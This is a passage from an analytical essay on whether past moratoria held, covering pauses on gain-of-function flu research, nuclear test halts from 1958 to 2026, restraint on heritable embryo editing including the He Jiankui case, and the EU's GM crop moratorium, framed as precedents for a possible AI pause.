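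The government can still put pressure on any institution that depends on its grants. Under the new policy, a university with federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous gain-of-function work on its premises, whoever funds it, and report it every year. This reaches much further than the voluntary request of 2014, but the government learns only about work that institutions choose to report or auditors catch.

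American funding also gives the US government some influence over research abroad. It helped pay for Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam, and the 2026 policy ends funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern." But it gives the US no influence over laboratories that other governments fund. In early 2013, European researchers could resume H5N1 work with their own governments' approval while American funding was still on hold. Wolinetz (2024), testifying to the US Senate, called the American oversight system arguably the most rigorous in the world. If she is right, an experiment that moves abroad to escape it will usually face weaker rules.

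### Did the pauses reduce the risk?

Supporters of the pauses can argue that fewer experiments meant fewer chances of an accident. The size of that benefit depends on the risk of each laboratory starting a pandemic, which nobody has measured. Suppose the 2014 pause kept ten laboratories away from this work for three years, or thirty laboratory-years in all. If each laboratory-year carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic, the pause avoided roughly a 3% chance of a pandemic, which would justify far more disruption than it caused. If the chance was one in a million, the pause avoided a 0.003% chance, and the scientists who complained about delay had the better case. The absence of a laboratory-made flu pandemic before, during or after the pause doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because a pandemic would be unlikely over so short a time under either one.

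Even the higher figure overstates the benefit if the laboratories did the same experiments later. A three-year delay only postpones the risk, unless the work becomes safer in the meantime or some of it never happens.

There is some evidence that the work became safer. The American precautions of 2013 were sensible, and after 2017 a panel outside the funding agency had to approve the riskiest projects. But the Dutch advisers had concluded that Fouchier's laboratory could continue under its original conditions, so the researchers' moratorium seems to have changed little at one of the two laboratories that started the dispute. Halting new experiments also didn't remove the altered viruses that already existed, and Müller was worried about laboratories keeping them at all. The halt couldn't take back the published papers either, and Brent said at the National Academies workshop that knowledge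 cannot be undone once obtained.

The amount of research that never happened is harder to measure. Few projects reached the HHS panel. Scientists may have stopped proposing risky ones, in which case the framework reduced the risk without rejecting many projects. The definition may also have been so narrow that risky projects escaped review. The Biden administration evidently thought it was too narrow, since it widened the rules in 2024.

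The 2014 pause did more to delay a few projects than to make the world safer, though the delay gave officials time to write rules that they might otherwise never have written. The 2025 suspension stops more work, but much of that work never carried a serious pandemic risk. If half of the stopped projects concern tuberculosis, the suspension probably does more harm and protects people less than the narrower 2014 pause did.

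## How did moratoria on nuclear testing begin, break down and last?

A nuclear test is an explosion set off to find out whether a bomb works, how powerful it is, or what it does to things nearby. Governments carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, and the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for over 1,700. Tests helped designers make warheads smaller, lighter and more powerful, so a country that stopped while its enemy went on could fall behind militarily, whereas the biologists who paused in 1974 risked losing a race to publish. Nuclear testing is the only one of the main cases in which rival great powers stopped something of military value, which makes it the closest precedent for a halt among states competing over AI.

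The first joint halt lasted less than three years and was followed by the heaviest testing in history. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own but resumed after nineteen months. The present halt grew out of separate national decisions between 1990 and 1996. It still holds, although the treaty meant to replace it has never entered into force.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the 1950s countries exploded most of their test bombs in the open air, and the wind carried the radioactive dust, or fallout, around the world. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb dropped fallout on inhabited Pacific islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists soon found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and human bones. Public demands for a ban grew in many countries.

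Soviet leaders had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s. At the end of March 1958 they announced that they would stop testing unilaterally. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this put the American government under great political pressure. The Soviets gave up little by stopping, since their scientists had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. When the Americans and British went ahead with their tests, the Soviets started again that autumn.

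President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, meanwhile agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference of scientists on how to detect secret tests. Treaty talks opened in Geneva on October 31, 1958, and the three powers suspended testing. They had rushed to finish their tests first, setting off a combined 116 explosions that year, more than in any previous year. The Soviets fired two more in the first days of the talks.

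The three governments had not signed an agreement to halt testing. Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year, and at the end of 1959 he declared that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers tested first. From then on the moratorium consisted of these public statements, and either side could withdraw its own at any time.

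The negotiators in Geneva argued mostly about how to verify a ban. An explosion in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion may leave only a tremor like a small earthquake's. In 1959 American scientists worked out that setting off the bomb in a large cavity could muffle the tremor. Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy and might discover that Moscow had far fewer nuclear weapons ready to use than it claimed.

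In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty in phases, starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviets refused, according to a chronology in Time. France, which had taken no part in the talks, tested its first bomb that month. In March the Soviets proposed a voluntary moratorium on all major tests, but the West would not accept it without adequate means of detection. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a planned summit collapsed.

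### The Soviet resumption

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he had pledged not to resume testing in the air and to exhaust diplomacy before resuming tests underground. The Geneva talks soon stalled again because the Soviets wanted a veto over any inspection, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Some American officials suspected that the Soviets were already testing in secret.

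On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, which Khrushchev rejected. On September 5, after three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground tests.

Khrushchev said his government had resumed testing "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany, according to Realtime1960s' retelling of the day's news, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall on August 13, but the Soviet preparations started earlier. Herbert Scoville of the CIA told American officials that the Soviets had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring and had worked vigorously on weapon design since 1958, according to the State Department documents in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963,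 Arms Control and Disarmament*. This was a rival's intelligence estimate, but a government can't prepare a series that large in two weeks.

The halt had stopped explosions but left both sides free to design bombs and prepare to test them, which helped whichever side moved first. Kennedy complained that the Soviets had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation." The United States needed two weeks to set off one small underground explosion and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets had.

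By then the Soviets had exploded a bomb that Americans estimated at fifty megatons, or fifty million tons of TNT, according to a chronology in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. It remains the largest man-made explosion. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, the most in any year. Herzog and Parson think the early moratorium nonetheless helped bring about the later treaty, because it signaled cooperation and showed that stopping was practical. Public fear of the renewed fallout probably helped at least as much.

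### The 1963 treaty

Negotiations continued after the moratorium ended. In the month the Soviets resumed testing, the powers agreed on a new forum of eighteen countries, which first met in March 1962, according to diplomats' recollections in ADST (2016). That October the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and afterwards both leaders wanted an agreement. By early 1963 they had narrowed their dispute over inspections, with the Americans asking for seven a year and the Soviets offering three, but neither side would go further.

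In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Each side could detect those from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check them. The treaty resembled the first phase of a ban that the Americans had proposed, and the Soviets had refused, in 1960.

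The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout without slowing the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground, and each carried out most of its tests after the treaty. France and China did not sign, and they continued testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. With less fallout to alarm the public, pressure for a complete ban weakened for years.

A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for over a decade, partly because of arguments over whether the Soviets were cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Seismologists had to estimate the size of a Soviet explosion from its tremor. The same explosion produces a stronger tremor in some kinds of rock than in others, so experts with the same recordings could disagree about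 whether a test had exceeded the limit. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, which helped settle the dispute.

### The Soviet halt of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped his country's nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration declined. Its officials called the offer propaganda, said the Soviets had just completed a run of tests, and argued that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

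The United States carried out more than twenty nuclear tests while the Soviet Union held off testing. Gorbachev then announced that his country would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on February 3, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26.

In 1986, during the halt, the Soviets let a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments near their main test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet governments had refused for decades to admit foreign monitors on terms the West would accept. Gorbachev could be more open partly because the halt left the visitors no tests to measure.

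A country could therefore halt testing alone for nineteen months, despite some drawbacks, and still fail to persuade its rival to join. In the 1990s the Soviet Union again stopped first, and this time the others followed.

### How testing stopped, 1990 to 1996

The last Soviet test took place on October 24, 1990, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Russian officials date their moratorium from that year, while Herzog and Parson date it from 1991, when the Soviet government formally announced it. Protest at home contributed heavily to the decision. After a test in Kazakhstan leaked radiation in 1989, a large anti-nuclear movement grew there, and the authorities closed the test site in 1991.

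France, where the Green Party was gaining strength, announced its own moratorium in 1992. The French decision influenced the US Congress, which halted American tests until at least July 1993 and set conditions for resuming them. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop as well. During talks on a full ban, President Clinton extended the American halt until the resulting treaty entered into force. The treaty has still not entered into force more than thirty years later, a delay that nobody expected.

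France and China carried out more tests before they committed to stopping. France resumed testing in 1995, and protests and boycotts followed around the world. Herzog and Parson credit the protests with bringing back the moratorium. But France completed six of its eight planned tests, which it wanted largely to check the computer models that would replace testing. China continued testing through the test-ban negotiations. It carried out its last announced test on July 29, 1996, and began its moratorium the next day.

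The negotiations in Geneva required consensus, and India objected to the final text. The treaty's supporters took it instead to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10, 1996. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual way to end such talks.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. The Russian delegation insisted on the list so that Russia would not be the only country bound, according to a former Russian negotiator in Novosti's Serbian report *Moskva poslala brutalno upozorenje*. The list also lets any of the 44 countries block the treaty, as the US did when its Senate rejected it in 1999. The great powers have stopped testing because of their own national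 policies, which they can change.

### Why the later halt has lasted

When the Cold War ended, the superpowers no longer needed a steady supply of new warheads, and both were short of money or had other uses for it. This explains why they stopped testing when they did. It explains less well why neither has resumed, since relations between Washington and Moscow have been bad for more than a decade.

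By the 1990s the great powers also had much less to learn from testing than in 1961. The United States had carried out over 1,000 tests and the Soviet Union over 700, compared with nearly 200 and about 80 when the first moratorium began in 1958. At that time both were still developing their hydrogen bombs. The designs they kept after 1992 had already worked. A halt to testing takes away the surest way of improving weapons, but it does not remove any weapon, and a country can build more copies of a tested design without another explosion. China's arsenal has grown during its moratorium.

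The countries that stopped testing also found a partial substitute for it. The United States spends billions of dollars on what it calls stockpile stewardship, which combines supercomputer simulations, laboratory experiments and regular inspection of old warheads. In some experiments, scientists squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting the self-sustaining chain reaction that makes a nuclear explosion. Scientists check the simulations against data from past tests, so the countries that tested most can rely on simulation most. The United States has kept open the possibility of testing again if it finds a serious fault in an important warhead that it can't diagnose without a test.

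The United States has a selfish reason to continue the halt. Experts interviewed for Defense News expected that if the Americans tested, other countries would too, and would catch up on knowledge that the Americans already have (Losey 2025, *Experts*). Any great power that broke the halt would also be blamed for it, and the French tests of 1995 showed that the blame could be considerable even for a country with many allies.

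The causes of the great powers' long halt in testing arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. But new nuclear powers, which had few or no earlier tests to draw on, did test after 1996 despite the same public disapproval and network of detectors. This suggests that the great powers stopped for so long mainly because they no longer needed to test much.

### Detecting a secret test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, runs a worldwide network to detect explosions even though the treaty is not in force. By early 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories, according to CTBTO (2026). They use four methods:

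- seismic stations record tremors in the ground
- hydroacoustic stations listen for sound waves in the oceans
- infrasound stations pick up low-frequency sound in the air
- radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases

Underground tests, the main obstacle to a full test ban in the 1950s and 1960s, are now much harder to hide. The monitoring network was designed to detect nuclear explosions of 1,000 tons of TNT or more, but it can detect 500 tons anywhere on Earth, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's tests, including the small first one in 2006. An explosion can be detected from other countries without the tester's cooperation, whereas AI development is digital and hard to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found that this was a common objection to the comparison in the studies it reviewed.

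Detection gets difficult below 500 tons. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the network will improve but will never detect explosions close to zero. The treaty relies on consultation for those and, as a last resort, on inspectors. In late 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practiced an inspection in Namibia. They can't carry out a real one until the treaty enters into force.

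This gap is central to a dispute about China. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, at Lop Nor, its test site in the western desert. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 and that China had muffled it by setting it off in a large underground chamber, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. American scientists had worried about this method in 1959. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said that the United States wanted an excuse to test.

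Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were far too weak for anyone to establish their cause from that data. Outsiders therefore have some evidence that doesn't depend on either government's word, but not enough to settle the question. Experienced weapons designers can probably learn something from explosions of this size, though much less than from the large tests of the Cold War.

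Governments also disagree about what counts as a test. Russia has conducted very small experiments that it considers legal but critics say break the treaty. In 2019 a group of senior advisers to the CTBTO said that all the signatories understood the treaty to ban explosions of any size (quoted in CTBTO, 2019).

### Tests since 1996

Three countries have openly tested since the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and none of them has signed it:

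- India set off five devices on May 11 and 13, 1998.
- Pakistan replied with tests on May 28 and 30, 1998, and claimed six devices.
- North Korea tested in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January 2016, September 2016 and September 2017.

India and Pakistan declared moratoria shortly after their 1998 tests and have kept to them. North Korea has not tested since 2017 and announced a suspension in 2018, but by June 2022, amid reports that it might test again, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty organization, was urging it to renew that commitment. None of these three countries' tests led the five older nuclear powers to resume testing. By contrast, a French test in 1960 gave the Soviets one of their arguments for ending the moratorium that had begun in 1958.

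### The moratorium in late 2026

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying it wanted the same legal position as the United States, which had never ratified. It remains a signatory and continues to support the treaty's monitoring network. In December 2023 it completed the last of the 32 stations on its territory, which still send data to Vienna.

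In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. But the Department of Energy tests American nuclear weapons, and it does so all the time without nuclear explosions (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Trump left it unclear whether he meant explosions, test flights of missiles or something else. In November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. By October 2026, however, the administration had still not clearly ruled out nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi!*.

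Days after Trump's announcement, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would respond in kind if the United States or anyone else tested. In September 2026 his foreign ministry called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada on September 30, 2026, using chemical rather than nuclear explosives. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), which looks after the country's warheads, said the experiment would help it detect small nuclear tests. Scientists had dug a cavity about 300 meters down to imitate the kind of muffled explosion that the United States accuses China of hiding. The US government was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026)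 in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February.

By November 2026, 188 countries had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, among them Tonga, which did both that July. Of the 44 countries whose ratification it needs, nine were missing, as another Kommersant article lists them:

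- The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia has signed but withdrawn its ratification.

Floyd warned that a test by any major nuclear power would probably set off others. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the international agencies in Vienna, said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. Russia promises not to be the first to resume testing. The Soviet government made much the same promise in 1959 and broke it two years later, although it had far more to gain from testing then than Russia has today.

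## Has the restraint on editing human embryos for birth held?

Heritable human genome editing means starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose genes scientists have altered, so that the child and its descendants inherit the change. Biologists and governments tried to hold it back before anyone had done it, whereas the nuclear powers gave up testing only after more than 2,000 explosions. A Chinese scientist carried out heritable editing anyway in 2018. Nobody has publicly reported another case since, but several American companies now hope to offer the procedure.

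### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Most gene editing uses CRISPR, a tool that researchers adapted in 2012 from a bacterial defense against viruses. A short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell often makes a small error when it repairs the cut, which can disable a gene. Newer versions, base editing and prime editing, can rewrite single letters of DNA without cutting both strands.

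Doctors already use CRISPR to edit patients' body (somatic) cells. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such treatment, Casgevy, for sickle cell disease. Many other countries have allowed trials of such editing, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024). A faulty edit may harm the patient, but the patient's children almost certainly won't inherit it.

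When scientists edit a single-cell embryo, every later cell inherits the change, including the germline cells that become eggs or sperm, so an accidental edit can also pass to later generations. Accidents are hard to rule out because CRISPR can cut in the wrong place, or it can alter only some of an embryo's cells, in which case a test on a few of them may miss the error.

The restraint described here covers only editing for birth. Researchers also edit human embryos for laboratory study and never put them in a womb, and some countries that forbid edited babies permit this work.

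### Two letters, a summit and many laws

In March 2015, amid rumors that somebody had already edited human embryos, two groups of scientists published warnings. Edward Lanphier, who ran Sangamo BioSciences, a company working on body-cell therapies, was lead author of a *Nature* comment titled "Don't edit the human germ line." A week later *Science* published a letter from 18 scientists, including the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, urging researchers not to try to create edited babies while society discussed the matter. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* notes that David Baltimore and Paul Berg, two of the organizers of Asilomar, signed the letter.

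In April Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China confirmed the rumors by reporting that it had edited human embryos. Scientists disagreed about whether the team should have done so, even though the embryos could never have developed into babies.

That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington, modeled on the Asilomar conference. Its organizing committee supported laboratory research but opposed any pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. The committee spoke only for itself (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*), and its position was not binding.

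Most of the ethics statements organizations issued over the next few years also opposed heritable editing for the time being, though only some asked for a moratorium, according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*. A 2017 report from the US National Academies went furthest in the other direction. It did not call for a moratorium and said that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, under strict oversight.

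National laws are a firmer barrier. The best published count is in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), for which Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues looked for policies in 106 countries. They found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none permitted it. Three had unclear policies, and the other 28 had no relevant policy. Two of the researchers worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, but the team published the documents behind each classification so that others could check them.

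The count combines legally binding prohibitions with ethics guidelines that carry no penalties. The Oviedo Convention, a treaty that 29 European countries have joined, is one of the binding ones. The count also dates from 2020. South Africa issued guidelines in 2024 that take a more encouraging tone toward heritable editing than other countries do, according to Zou and colleagues.

In the United States, the main barrier is a provision in the annual budget that has, since December 2015, forbidden the FDA to spend money reviewing any application that involves an embryo with heritable changes. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and the trial may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. The law treats an application involving such an embryo as never received, so the 30 days never start and no trial can lawfully begin.

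This budget provision is closer to a moratorium than a ban because it expires with each budget unless Congress renews it. A separate budget provision denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private companies can still fund it. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, expected federal criminal charges against anyone who made an edited baby before it was legal. He added in Stanford Law School's *The First Gene-edited Babies* that a case might raise the question of whether an edited embryo counts as a drug under FDA law.

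### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui (surname He), an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to make babies who could not catch HIV. His team recruited eight couples in which the man had the virus, and forged a certificate of ethical approval, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report of the verdict, *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019).

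The team fertilized the women's eggs in a laboratory, injecting CRISPR along with the sperm to edit CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people naturally lack 32 letters of this gene and resist most strains of the virus. The team implanted edited embryos, and two of the women became pregnant. One had twin girls and the other had one child.

The experiment had little medical point. Experts quickly objected that fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child without editing. The experiment may also have failed, because neither twin seems to have the exact 32-letter deletion, according to *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies*. The full data have never been published.

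The reporter Antonio Regalado found the trial in a Chinese registry of clinical trials and reported it on November 25 in MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). He Jiankui announced the twins' birth the same day. More than 100 Chinese scientists denounced him the next day. Later that week he defended the work at a second international summit on genome editing, in Hong Kong, and said another pregnancy was under way.

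In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Authorities also barred him for life from working in reproductive technology, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Scientist Who Edited Babies' Genes Sentenced to Prison* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. China's ethical guidelines had prohibited heritable editing since 2003, but breaking them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged the three with practicing medicine without a license.

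China then closed the gap. Its new civil code, adopted in May 2020, covered research on human genes and embryos, and a criminal law amendment that December made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Stricter rules on ethical review followed in 2023. Guidelines from July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed," but say China may consider it once scientists have resolved the safety issues and society broadly agrees. Zhang (2024), in *China's ethics guidelines*, counts the guidelines as at least the fourth national version of the ban. Zou and colleagues see a friendlier attitude to innovation in them. Both may be right, since the guidelines keep the ban but also describe how it could end.

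### The 2019 call for a moratorium

On March 13, 2019, *Nature* published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, in which Lander, Baylis and colleagues called for a formal global moratorium. The 18 signers included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who both helped develop CRISPR, and, once again, Paul Berg. They wanted each country to pledge voluntarily, rather than by treaty, not to allow heritable editing unless it met certain conditions. The conditions included a compelling medical case and a consensus in society, according to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*. Laboratory research and the treatment of body cells could continue.

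Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health, strongly backed the proposal. Doudna did not sign it and instead supported the national academies, which were already setting up an international commission to work out standards, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019). BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quoted another objection, that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus.

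That is probably true of He Jiankui, but it applies to the academies' standards as well, since better standards will not stop a scientist who forges an ethics certificate. National pledges would at least have pushed governments to review their own laws, including China's, which had the gap.

The commission reported in 2020 with eleven recommendations on how countries might one day move to clinical use. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and was to review progress within three years, but no review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*. The International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted." No formal global moratorium followed, and the restraint continued through national rules and professional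 opinions.

### A broken norm or a strong one?

The 2018 case can support opposite conclusions. On one reading, it shows that the norm was weak. Three years of public statements failed to stop one associate professor, and ethics review failed to catch him. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Year After the "CRISPR Babies" Bombshell* recounts that some foreign scientists had known of his plans and kept quiet, which led *Nature* to ask why. The organizers of the Hong Kong summit called clinical trials too risky for now, but the same statement said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward them. If the leaders of a field respond to a violation by planning how to do the same thing properly, the rule they are defending is only temporary.

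What happened next can also be read as evidence that the norm was strong. He Jiankui apparently expected admiration, but he lost his job and went to prison. China, which many Western scientists had considered too lenient, had no law written for the purpose when it imprisoned him, and it later passed one. Others who wanted to edit embryos for birth have held back. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he could not get approval from the Russian authorities and has not gone ahead. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* describes the scandal as a major cause of the hesitancy about heritable editing since.

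The first reading better describes the years before 2018, when a scientist could break the norm without expecting much punishment, and the second fits the years since. But the evidence that nobody has followed He Jiankui is weaker than the evidence that nobody has secretly set off a large nuclear explosion, because there is no equivalent of the seismic network for detecting edited births. He's trial came to light because his team had registered it and a reporter found the registration, and he was planning to announce it anyway. A clinic that wanted no publicity might keep the birth of an edited child secret for years.

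### How little had to be given up

The restraint has also required little sacrifice. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child through in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which a clinic creates several embryos, tests them and implants an unaffected one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, each embryo has a one in two chance of inheriting it, so the chance that four usable embryos all carry the disease is one in 16. For a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, when both parents are healthy carriers, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected, and the chance that all four are affected is one in 256.

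Editing is the only way for a couple to have a healthy, genetically related child if all their embryos would inherit a disease, for example when both parents have two copies of a harmful recessive variant. Such couples are very rare. Greely says in TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* that editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction."

A larger group can use screening but may end up with too few embryos. Ian Watts, a Californian engineer who carries the variant for a degenerative nerve disease, went through three rounds of IVF with his partner and got eight embryos with normal chromosomes. Only three were free of the variant. The couple want three or four children, and not every embryo leads to a birth. Editing the other five might help them, but another round of IVF might too.

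A country that forbids heritable editing denies its citizens a treatment that would help few of them and doesn't yet exist. Scientists gave up less by accepting this norm than they did under the recombinant DNA moratorium, which delayed experiments that most of a field was eager to do. That makes it harder to know how well the norm would hold if many people wanted to break it. Human reproductive cloning has much the same history. Greely recalled in a 2015 essay for Stanford Law School that scientists almost universally denounced it but never formally called for a moratorium, and that the few people who claimed to have tried it were outside the mainstream.

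Demand would be much larger if editing could make children taller or more intelligent. It can't do this now, but some companies already screen embryos for height and IQ, so some parents are willing to pay to influence these traits.

### The start-ups and the ten-year call

Three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, emerged in 2025 aiming to edit embryos for pregnancy, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), a Hungarian report. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for patients often cost millions.

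On May 27, 2025, two scientific societies and a trade group for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium. They cited the lack of safety evidence and of a worldwide ethical consensus, and the small number of uses when other therapies are advancing quickly, according to ISCT (2025), one of the societies. The call has no legal force, and the three groups repeated it in November after news reports about the start-ups. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August 2026 and put the lack of medical need first.

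These groups have an interest in the moratorium, since another scandal over edited babies could damage their field. They would also lose little by it, because their members mostly work on treatments for body cells. Their arguments may still be right, but their call is weaker evidence of self-restraint than the 1974 letter was.

Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York, which tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie was once personally involved with He Jiankui, who is out of prison and doing research again, but she says he has no part in the company.

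In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University used base editing to edit early human embryos with notable precision. A European survey published in July found more people in favor of embryo editing than against it. Most scientists still think it is too early to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Better safety data would satisfy only some opponents of editing embryos for birth. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that the companies will rush, make a mistake and set the field back. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society fears a market in engineered children, which safer editing would bring closer. This mix of objections may help the moratorium last, as with other moratoria adopted for mixed reasons.

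By late 2026 the companies were still at the laboratory stage, and no country was known to have approved a pregnancy. The American budget provision was still in force that September, but it binds only people who work under American law. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and emerita law professor at the University of Wisconsin, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism," in which clinics open wherever the rules are looser. A company would need only one country willing to let it operate, and in 2020 more than two dozen of the countries surveyed had no policy on the matter.

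## Has a halt ever held against large profits?

Industry lost little in the halts described so far. Biologists postponed a few types of experiment, the nuclear powers already had working warheads, and no company was selling embryo editing. Pausing AI would cost developers and their investors far more, so halts that hurt a profitable industry are a better guide to whether an AI pause could hold.

Governments have imposed several such halts. The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops, most whaling countries gave up commercial hunting, the world phased out a family of ozone-damaging chemicals, and Germany closed its nuclear power stations. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) collects most of these cases to find out whether protest could restrain AI. It also includes two solar geoengineering experiments that scientists called off even though the technology might save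 the world trillions of dollars.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Most genetically modified (GM) crops contain added genes that let them survive weedkiller or make their own insecticide. World sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, according to *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's longer study of the protests against GM crops. Three companies, Monsanto, Syngenta and Aventis, held about half the market.

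GM crops reached Europe in March 1996, just as the mad cow disease scandal was destroying trust in the food industry. The disease had nothing to do with GM crops, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition to them rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Campaigners persuaded the big supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and activists tore up test fields. The de facto moratorium on new approvals followed in 1999. Herzog and Parson explain that EU rules also let any country keep out an EU-approved crop by citing a risk to health or the environment.

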